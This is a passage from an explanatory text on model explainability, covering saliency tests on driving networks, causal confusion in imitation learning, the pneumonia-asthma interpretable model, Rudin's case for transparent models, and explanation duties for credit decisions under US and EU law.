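The example cited in the 2017 tutorial is PilotNet, a network that NVIDIA trained to steer from a single front camera. Its output is 1/r, where r is the turning radius, so driving straight corresponds to zero. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, wanted a heatmap that the test car's computer could calculate quickly. PilotNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and the method uses only the convolutional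 layers:

1. In each layer, average all the feature maps to get one map of how active the layer is at each position.
2. Enlarge the top layer's map to the size of the map below and multiply the two, position by position.
3. Enlarge the product, multiply it by the next map down, and continue to the input image.
4. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

Because the activities are multiplied across layers, a region scores highly only if it is active in every layer. A region with activity 0.9 in one layer and 0.1 in the next scores 0.09, while a region with 0.4 in both scores 0.16.

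The highlighted regions, which Bojarski and colleagues call salient objects, were mostly things a human driver would use. They included lane markings, the lower edges of parked cars and the grass at the edge of an unmarked road. The method gave a low score to a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. It also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although as far as the researchers knew, the training data contained no vehicles of that kind.

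However, the calculation never uses the fully connected layers, which perform much of the computation that turns visual features into a steering command. Replacing their weights with random numbers would change the steering but not the heatmap. The heatmap therefore shows which regions strongly activate the convolutional layers, but a separate test is needed to establish whether those regions also determine the steering.

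Bojarski and colleagues ran such a test on 200 images. They selected the pixels above a threshold in the heatmap, widened these regions by 30 pixels, and shifted only them sideways. Then they shifted only the background, and finally the whole image. Shifting the salient regions changed the median steering output almost as much as shifting the whole image, and the change grew in proportion to the shift. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

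Shifting a region is more realistic than covering it with a black square, because an off-center car really does see the lane markings in a different place. The result is convincing evidence that the highlighted regions together controlled the steering in typical images. It is weaker evidence about individual objects, since the steering might have depended only on the lane markings and not on the bushes. The widened regions may also have covered much of the road, and the researchers did not compare them with other regions of the same size, such as a fixed strip along the lane.

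The later version of PilotNet described in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) outputs a path instead of a steering value, so the test would need a new target.

### Removing the spots that make no difference

Kim and Canny (2017) tested highlighted spots one at a time in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. Their steering network divides the image into a 10 × 20 grid and gives each position an attention weight, with the weights summing to one. A high weight means only that the network passes on more information from that position. For example, the network may give a high weight to trees where road signs often stand, even when no sign is there.

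They therefore filtered the attention map:

1. Draw 500 random points from the map, with more points where attention is high.
2. Group nearby points into clusters, or blobs, and draw an outline around each.
3. Set all pixels inside one outline to zero and run the network again.
4. Keep the blob if the steering prediction gets worse, and otherwise delete it from the map.

On two collections of driving video, 62 and 58 percent of the blobs had no effect on the steering, so the unfiltered map contained more false reasons than real ones. The attention mechanism had almost no effect on accuracy. On the first collection, the average steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on a setting, and 2.54 degrees for a similar network without it.

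The filter is a form of occlusion, so it can also miss features that back each other up. If the network can follow either the left or the right lane marking, hiding one changes little, and the filter may delete both. The filter also keeps a blob only if hiding it reduces accuracy, so it could delete a blob that misleads the network, because hiding that blob would improve the steering. An engineer looking for shortcuts would want to keep those blobs, and should therefore record any change in the output, better or worse.

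### Relevance as a warning signal

A fleet of cars produces far too many heatmaps for people to inspect. In *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduced each explanation to three numbers and asked whether these predict when a planner will make a mistake. The study, published in May and extended in August, covers three planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, on nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded with six cameras.

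Their explanation method divides the six images into regions and searches for the set that best accounts for the planned path. A good set is sufficient, meaning that the planner produces nearly the same path when given only those regions, and necessary, meaning that the path changes a lot when they are hidden. The method measures the difference between two paths by the distance between their points. Trying every set would take too long, so the search builds one step by step, each time adding whatever improves it most. It first chooses among large groups of regions, then among the regions within the chosen groups.

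Three statistics then summarize where the relevance lies:

- **Entropy** measures how widely relevance is spread over all the images. If p_i is pixel i's share, the entropy is −Σ p_i log p_i. It is zero if one pixel has everything and log N if N pixels share equally.
- **Within-camera variance** is the average squared distance of the relevance from its center in each image, with more weight for cameras that have more relevance.
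- **The Gini coefficient** measures how unequally the cameras share the relevance. With six cameras it is 0 if they all have the same amount, 0.33 if the front camera has half and the others a tenth each, and 0.83 if one camera has everything.

Yang and colleagues combined the three statistics in a simple model that predicts whether the planned path would hit something. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance. As controls, they predicted collisions from descriptions of the scene alone. One set described the number and layout of objects, and another contained ten measures such as the car's speed and the number of approaching vehicles.

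| Planner | Object layout only | Ten scene measures only | Relevance statistics only | Ten measures and relevance | Minutes per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 4.5 |
| UniAD | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 21 |
| GenAD | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 3 |

The relevance statistics reached 0.77 for all three planners, against 0.55 to 0.64 for object layout. They did about as well on scenes not used to fit the model. Their advantage over the ten scene measures was smaller for BridgeAD and UniAD. For GenAD, the ten measures together did worse than chance, although speed alone reached 0.65, so the combined model probably fit poorly and is a weak baseline.

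When the researchers replaced their search with RISE, which hides random parts of the image, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.73. RISE also did worse on insertion and deletion tests, so more faithful explanations may give better warnings, though comparing two methods is not enough to establish this. The most informative statistic was entropy for BridgeAD and UniAD but within-camera variance for GenAD, so a warning rule tuned on one planner may not work on another.

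An AUROC of 0.77 is well above chance but much too low for a usable alarm. Such an alarm might catch 70 percent of dangerous moments and go off in 30 percent of safe ones. If one moment in 1,000 is dangerous, it would produce more than 400 false alarms for every real one. The signal is more useful for choosing which recordings to examine. When Yang and colleagues flagged the riskiest 10 percent of cases in new scenes, they found 40 to 42 percent of the cases with the largest path errors, about four times as many as a random selection would find. When explanations take minutes, the flagging has to be done after the drive.

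### What recorded drives leave unproved

The nuScenes results come from open-loop testing, in which the planner proposes a path for each recorded moment but the recording continues as the human driver drove it. A "collision" is therefore a planned path that overlaps with an object. In reality, the planner might have corrected the path a moment later, or the other driver might have braked. But small errors that each look harmless could together take the car off the road. The error measure compares the plan with the human's path, so it penalizes passing a parked van on a different but equally safe line.

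In the August version, Yang and colleagues added closed-loop tests in CARLA, a driving simulator in which the planner's decisions move the car. Over ten scenarios, the relevance statistics distinguished the periods before collisions from similar periods without a collision, with an average AUROC of 0.74. This answers part of the objection, because the signal also appears when the planner's decisions affect what the car encounters next. The tests don't show that a warning would come early enough to prevent a crash, or that the result holds on real roads. Yang and colleagues also warn against treating the scores as a safety certificate.

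### Comparing two models by their heatmaps

In November 2026, the XPeng team used heatmaps to check whether its driving model still used the same visual cues after compression. The team had compressed the visual information that reaches the model's language component so that the model could run on a car's computer. The compressed model's path errors were within 1.2 percent of the original's.

They applied integrated gradients to the planned path, accumulating gradients between a baseline and the input, and drew the results as heatmaps for all seven cameras. In a daytime left turn, both models' heatmaps highlighted the car ahead, a cyclist on the right and a pedestrian near the crossing. In a left turn at night, both highlighted the traffic signal and parts of the vehicle in front. The compressed model's relevance was concentrated more on such objects and less on sky, buildings and vegetation,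 though this varied between cameras. In one view, its heatmap highlighted a road user at the front left more clearly than the other model's did.

The team calls this analysis qualitative because it consists of describing pictures. They show seven scenes, report no measure of overlap between the heatmaps, and did not remove the cyclist to see whether either path changed. They suggest only that the additional road user "may indicate" another cue. They also don't describe the baseline or how they reduced 72 points to one target score, either of which could change the heatmaps. The driving tests are much stronger evidence that compression did little harm. A specific follow-up based on the heatmaps would be to erase the road user at the front left and compare how the two planned paths respond.

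### Learning to brake from the brake light

A model trained to imitate a driver can learn a shortcut that ordinary classifiers rarely have available, because the driver's actions affect what the camera records next. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One model is given images of the road and the dashboard, and another is given the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, even though braking is what turns the light on.

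A rough calculation shows why a normal accuracy test misses this. Suppose a ten-minute recording has 6,000 frames and the driver brakes 20 times. A model that brakes whenever the brake light was on in the latest frame is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, which is 40 frames, so it is right 99.3 percent of the time. On the road, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only once the car is braking.

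To show that this can happen in trained networks, de Haan and colleagues added a small symbol for the player's previous action to the screen of several video games. In Pong, the network trained with the symbol predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better than the network trained without it, but played worse.

Wang and others compared driving models in a realistic video game. A model that received the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one that did not. But when it drove, it covered 46 percent less distance, had 6.5 collisions on average instead of 3.4, and needed more than twice as many interventions. The collision counts varied widely, but the model with past positions did worse on every measure of actual driving. Past positions are useful, but they also reveal what the driver was just doing.

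To fix this, they test which variables the model should use. With n variables there are 2^n possible selections, so they train one network that can work with any selection. They let it drive with different selections and keep those that earn the highest reward, or ask an expert what to do in situations where the network's actions differ most between selections. Others remove the misleading input during training. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes how ChauffeurNet, an earlier driving model, was trained with the car's past motion randomly removed.

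*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes this problem as a persistent hazard and lists two common forms. In the inertia problem, a model that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a model that receives past observations learns to repeat its previous action. More data does not necessarily help, because in the paper's robot-control setting, copying an input solves the imitation task exactly.

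### Would a heatmap reveal it?

Occlusion would probably show an engineer that the model relies on the dashboard light, if the engineer looked at the right frame. Suppose the model outputs 1 (brake) when the light is on and 0 when it is off. In a frame from the middle of braking, covering the light with black changes the output from 1 to 0, so the light gets a score of 1. The pedestrian gets a score of 0 because covering the pedestrian doesn't change the output.

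In the frame where the pedestrian first steps out, the light is still off. Covering the unlit light with black doesn't change the model's output, and neither does covering the pedestrian, so the heatmap is blank just when the model fails. The engineer could learn more by testing which changes to the image would make the model brake. Switching the light on would make it brake, but adding a second pedestrian would not.

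Many confusing cues have no visible location in the image. For example, a heatmap over the images cannot include the car's speed when it enters the model as a number. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that models have reached competitive driving scores from the car's own state and navigation instructions alone. Yang and colleagues found that the car's speed predicted UniAD's path errors better than all three relevance statistics together. A fast car makes larger errors anyway, so this doesn't prove that UniAD ignores the road, but it is a good reason to score speed alongside the pixels.

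A model can also infer its own speed from how the scene moves between frames. Relevance would then probably fall on lane markings and parked cars, as it would for a sensible driving model, so the heatmap would make a copycat look competent.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, found a similar ambiguity in GTRS, a model that rates many possible paths by separate criteria. They broke its internal activity into features and traced how each affected the ratings. A feature that responds to a car close ahead also influenced the rating for obeying traffic lights, presumably because cars often queue at lights. This fault would matter at a red light with no queue, but few people would spot it from a heatmap that highlighted the car ahead during a stop at a red light.

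A more basic limit is that relevance scores describe only the model, whereas causal confusion is a difference between what determines the model's actions and what determines the driver's. A high score for speed could mean that the model slows for a sharp bend, as it should, or that it is repeating its last action. To tell these apart, one can change the speed input while keeping the images the same, or let the car drive in a simulator and see whether it ever starts from a standstill.

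Researchers could also measure how often explanation methods find such cues. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) uses a version of the CARLA simulator in which icons on the camera image depend on the driver's action. The icons don't affect the car or the expert, so a model that relies on them has learned a known spurious cue. The paper uses this setup to test a training method, but it would work equally well for testing whether heatmaps reveal a planted shortcut.

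### False security

Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025), in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, argue that heatmaps computed after the decision can mislead people about what a driving model uses. They cite a survey in which Atakishiyev and others say that Grad-CAM sometimes highlights road edges the model never used, giving users a "false sense of security". They prefer models that produce an action and a reason in words at the same time, which they say eliminates mismatches between the two.

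A driving model that produces an action and an explanation together may still state a reason that did not cause the action. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* cites a benchmark on which driving models' accuracy in answering questions about causes was uncorrelated with the accuracy of their planned paths. A fluent explanation that mentions a pedestrian could therefore falsely reassure a passenger, just as a highlighted region on a screen could.

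The objection is well supported where nobody has tested the heatmap. More than half of Kim and Canny's attention blobs had no effect on the steering, and a viewer could not have told by eye which ones they were. The objection is weaker against Bojarski and colleagues' heatmaps, because moving the highlighted regions changed the steering. But that test covered only lane keeping with one camera, so it is not evidence that a car will brake for a child.

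Developers can get more from these methods because they can act on a suspicion and measure the result. Motzkus and Bernhard switched off internal features associated with bad decisions and improved measures of collision avoidance and traffic-light compliance without retraining. They also found that removing the rear camera from another driving model, iPad, left the internal features they examined unchanged. Someone approving the car for lane changes would need to know this, but a passenger watching a heatmap of the front view would have no reason to ask about the rear camera.

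## When to use a transparent model instead, and what a duty to explain requires

Developers who are free to change a model can replace it with a transparent one, whose formula or rules are simple enough for people to follow. Examples are a short list of if-then rules, a table of points to add up, and a sum of curves, one for each input variable. Nobody then needs a separate method to find out how the inputs affected a decision.

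### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tested machine learning for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the inputs. But a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

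The pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that helps decide whom to admit has to predict what would happen without that treatment, and this model would have dangerously underestimated the risk for patients with asthma.

The researchers knew how to correct the networks for asthma, for instance by retraining them without asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received especially intensive care, a network might have recommended sending them home. They chose logistic regression, where anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

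Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 input variables, and trained a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions:

log-odds of death = β_0 + Σ_j f_j(x_j) + Σ_ij f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Each f_j is a curve for one variable, and each f_ij is a small colored grid for a pair. The model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a doctor can read the whole model in 56 graphs. The curve for age runs from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those aged 85 and over. Without the pair terms, a patient in the oldest group has odds of dying about 1.8 (e^0.6) times those of an otherwise identical patient under 50.

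The readable model was as accurate as the opaque ones in the comparison, both for pneumonia deaths and for a larger task, predicting which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths (AUC) | Readmission (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
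| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The new model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. Caruana and colleagues say it can be repaired by deleting the asthma graph or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the graph gives a patient with asthma the same score as an otherwise identical patient without asthma, which is still too low if asthma is dangerous. How far to raise the graph is a medical judgment, because the data can't show how these patients would do without intensive care. The repaired model may well do slightly worse on the test data, because they contain the same pattern, but that is no reason to undo the repair.

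The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because these patients also got earlier and more intensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project, adds that the 1990s network had probably learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed, because the rule-based system had produced no rules about them.

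Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. In a talk, Caruana (2022) called the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive.

Relevance scores might also have exposed the asthma problem in the neural network, since asthma would probably have had negative Shapley values for many patients. The additive model's advantage is that its graphs describe it exactly. Without pairwise terms, Shapley values, occlusion and integrated gradients all give the same score, f_j(x_j) minus f_j at the baseline, and changing one graph doesn't change the others.

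### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should build interpretable models, rather than explain opaque ones, for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment.

Her first premise is that opaque models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones when the data consist of meaningful variables. American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors, to predict whether a person will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules did about as well as COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organizers asked for a black box with an explanation,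 but interpretable models performed equally well.

Rudin suspects that this is common. A data set usually allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set, and a large and varied set probably contains a readable model. Finding it can be hard. The program that produced the three rules minimizes

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ · (number of rules),

so with λ = 0.01, an additional rule has to correct at least 1 percent of the examples. The pneumonia results support the premise, but the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 in the older study also shows that a very simple model can be much worse. A fair comparison needs a good readable model.

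Rudin next argues that explanations cannot be completely faithful, because one that was would be the model itself. If a simplified copy agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 percent. This is a strong objection to using a simplified copy in place of the whole model, but a weaker one to relevance scores, which can be exactly right about what they measure and still leave a lot out.

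Her third point is about what explanations omit. In her example, the heatmaps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" in the same photograph of a dog look essentially the same. Some methods separate classes better, but even a good heatmap doesn't show what the network did with the highlighted region.

Opaque scores are also hard to combine with other information. COMPAS scores leave out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A points table would let them see which factors are included. One table in her paper adds a point for two or more prior arrests and a point for being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts a point for being 40 or older. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests gets 2 points, which corresponds to a 73.1 percent risk of arrest within three years. A 45-year-old with the same record gets 0 points, which corresponds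 to a 26.9 percent risk.

Her last premise is that complicated models make mistakes more likely. If clerks have a 1 percent chance of a typing error on each of 130 factors, about 73 percent of forms (1 − 0.99^130) will contain at least one error. This is an argument against using many inputs, since a readable formula with 130 inputs would have the same problem.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This seems easier to defend, and it would produce evidence on the disputed question of whether interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes.

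### Images, language and other people's models

Individual pixels have no meaning, so neither a points table nor a sum of curves helps with photographs. Rudin proposes using a prototype network, which selects parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and classifies a new photograph by adding up its similarities to these parts. Such networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were derived from. But a deep network still computes the similarities, so a user can see that one throat resembles another without knowing whether the resemblance is in color or texture. Rudin criticizes heatmaps for much the same reason.

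*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presented Steerling-8B in August 2026. Before this model produces a token, its internal signal passes through a module that scores each possible token. Each score is an exact sum of contributions from concepts that people can understand, plus a remainder for what those concepts miss. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. To make this possible, the developer, Guide Labs, built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labeled over a trillion tokens of text with them.

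Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. That gap reflects both the use of concepts and the smaller amount of training. Guide Labs also trained models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found that the module reduced performance slightly, by an amount that didn't grow with scale. This comparison is better evidence that a model can be made readable with little loss of performance, though an 8-billion-parameter model is no substitute for the strongest current systems. People can read the sum over concepts but not the computation that detects a concept in the text, so tracing an answer to particular words still requires relevance scores.

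Many people who need an explanation have no say in how the model is built. An auditor, a rejected applicant or a hospital that has bought a finished product can ask for a transparent model, but has to examine the existing one in the meantime. Sellers have little reason to offer a transparent model because, as Rudin notes, it is hard to charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

People can also misread a transparent model, which shows what it does but not why a pattern is in the data. A reader who knew nothing about intensive care could take the asthma graph to mean that asthma protects against pneumonia. In the same model, 91 percent of patients have a heart rate of zero, which stands for "normal or not measured". If two variables are so correlated that they are nearly identical, Lasso, a method for fitting short linear formulas, may keep one and drop the other, and *The Attribution Impossibility*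 points out that the one it keeps then looks infinitely more important.

For a table of named variables, it makes sense to fit a good additive model or points table first and to use an opaque model only if the gain in accuracy matters for the decision. For photographs, free text and models that someone else built, relevance scores are often the only practical option.

### Reasons for a refused loan

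Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, implemented by Regulation B, American lenders must give the "principal reasons" for turning down an applicant. Shanklin and colleagues (November 2026) examine what this duty requires of an explanation. According to the official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not omit a factor that was a principal reason. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

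The interpretation does not require a particular method of choosing the reasons. In one of its examples, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people at or slightly above the passing score, and in another, with the average for all applicants. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that the duty applies fully to complex algorithms, but withdrew that guidance in 2025. The duty remains in force after a 2026 revision of Regulation B.

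If a model has no interactions, the reasons for denying credit follow from its formula. For other models, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a procedure developed at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The procedure computes each variable's Shapley value for the log-odds of default, using an applicant whom the model would approve as the baseline. The variables with the largest values become the stated reasons.

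They demonstrated it on simulated data for 50,000 credit-card customers with 10 variables. Their neural network was constrained so that, for example, more overdue accounts could never lower the predicted risk. This partial transparency cost nothing in accuracy, with a test AUC of 0.797 compared with 0.787 for an unconstrained network. The bank in the example rejects anyone whose risk of default is above 25 percent. The reference applicant has the 75th-percentile value of every variable and a risk of 1.6 percent. These are the shares of the difference for two rejected applicants, after related variables have been combined into groups:

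| Group of variables | Applicant A (risk 29.4%) | Applicant B (risk 85.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Recent credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Overdue accounts | 0% | 75.7% |
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Use of available credit | 0.5% | −0.3% |

Grouping the variables can change which reasons the notice gives. When Nair and colleagues scored B's variables separately, two measures of overdue debt ranked first, at 31.3 and 28.9 percent, followed by credit history at 26.5 percent. A notice with two reasons would then have listed overdue debt twice and left out credit history.

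*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that a high score for a group of credit-card variables does not show whether the notice should name high utilization, a high balance or a low limit. A lender also can't generally calculate a group's Shapley value by adding up its variables' individual values.

The choice of reference applicant matters even more. On the log-odds scale, applicant A is at −0.88, the approval threshold is at −1.10, and the reference applicant is at −4.12. Applicant A missed approval by 0.22, but the procedure explains a difference of 3.24. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval. Such a reference also agrees with the official example of people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows one, although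 the demonstration didn't use it.

Shanklin and colleagues find no comparable justification for the way Shapley values divide joint effects. In their example, a short credit history and high utilization together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to credit history and 2 to utilization, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the utilization would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the utilization figure was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

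Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the same weakness as occlusion. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger the penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking misses both. The law does not specify which ranking to use. A lender could compute both rankings and have someone review the cases where the reasons differ. Even then, the stated reason may change when the lender retrains the model.

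### European law and product rules

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organizations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output. Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the deployer bases the decision on a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one for credit scoring, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

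Neither article mentions relevance scores. These scores could help identify the main elements of a decision, but they can't show what role the system played, for instance whether an employee reviewed its output.

The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Parliament adopted amendments in June 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that they postpone the main duties for Annex III systems, which would include those in Article 13, to December 2, 2027, and other high-risk duties to August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the changes as mostly cosmetic and a way of buying time.

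The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties and was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and until Article 13 applies, a deployer may not have the information needed for a meaningful explanation. Anyone who wants to rely on Article 86 now would need to check the amended text.

Article 86 is limited to Annex III, so it does not cover diagnostic software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval rules. Both sectors have some transparency requirements of their own, but the best-known ones do not require a score for each input. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act exempts certain decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but the exemption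 does not apply to software that analyzes medical images. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a recorder for events such as a request for the driver to take over. A regulator reviewing a particular product may still ask what its decisions depend on.

### What to report with the scores

Whatever the law requires, anyone who publishes relevance scores can use the ten-item checklist that Sarpong and Commey proposed in July 2026. They illustrated it with a credit model:

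| What to report | Credit example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and target score | Boosted trees, one applicant's probability of default |
| 2. Input units, grouping and display | 14 columns of a table |
| 3. Baseline | 1,000 records from the training data |
| 4. Meaning of "absent" | Interventional |
| 5. Path or sampling method | Exact TreeSHAP |
| 6. Mathematical properties | Completeness, symmetry, consistency and others |
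| 7. Approximation error and random seeds | Exact, so no sampling error |
| 8. Randomization test | Similarity to scores from a randomized model below 0.1 |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Income and debt-to-income ratio correlate at 0.71 |

The example is short enough for a footnote, but a careful reader could still question it. The 1,000 baseline records are themselves a sample, so the scores do have some sampling error. The ninth item calls for a measure of stability as well as faithfulness, and the example gives only infidelity. The infidelity of 0.012 is also less impressive than it looks, because it is an average squared error and its square root is about 0.11. If the output is a probability, the scores typically mispredict the effect of a change by about 11 percentage points.

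Two additions would make the checklist more useful for decisions about people. The first is how often the leading variables change when the developer retrains the model, since the random seeds in the seventh item affect only the calculation of the scores. The second is the model's new output after changing each variable named as a reason, which would show applicant A whether fewer credit inquiries would have been enough for approval.
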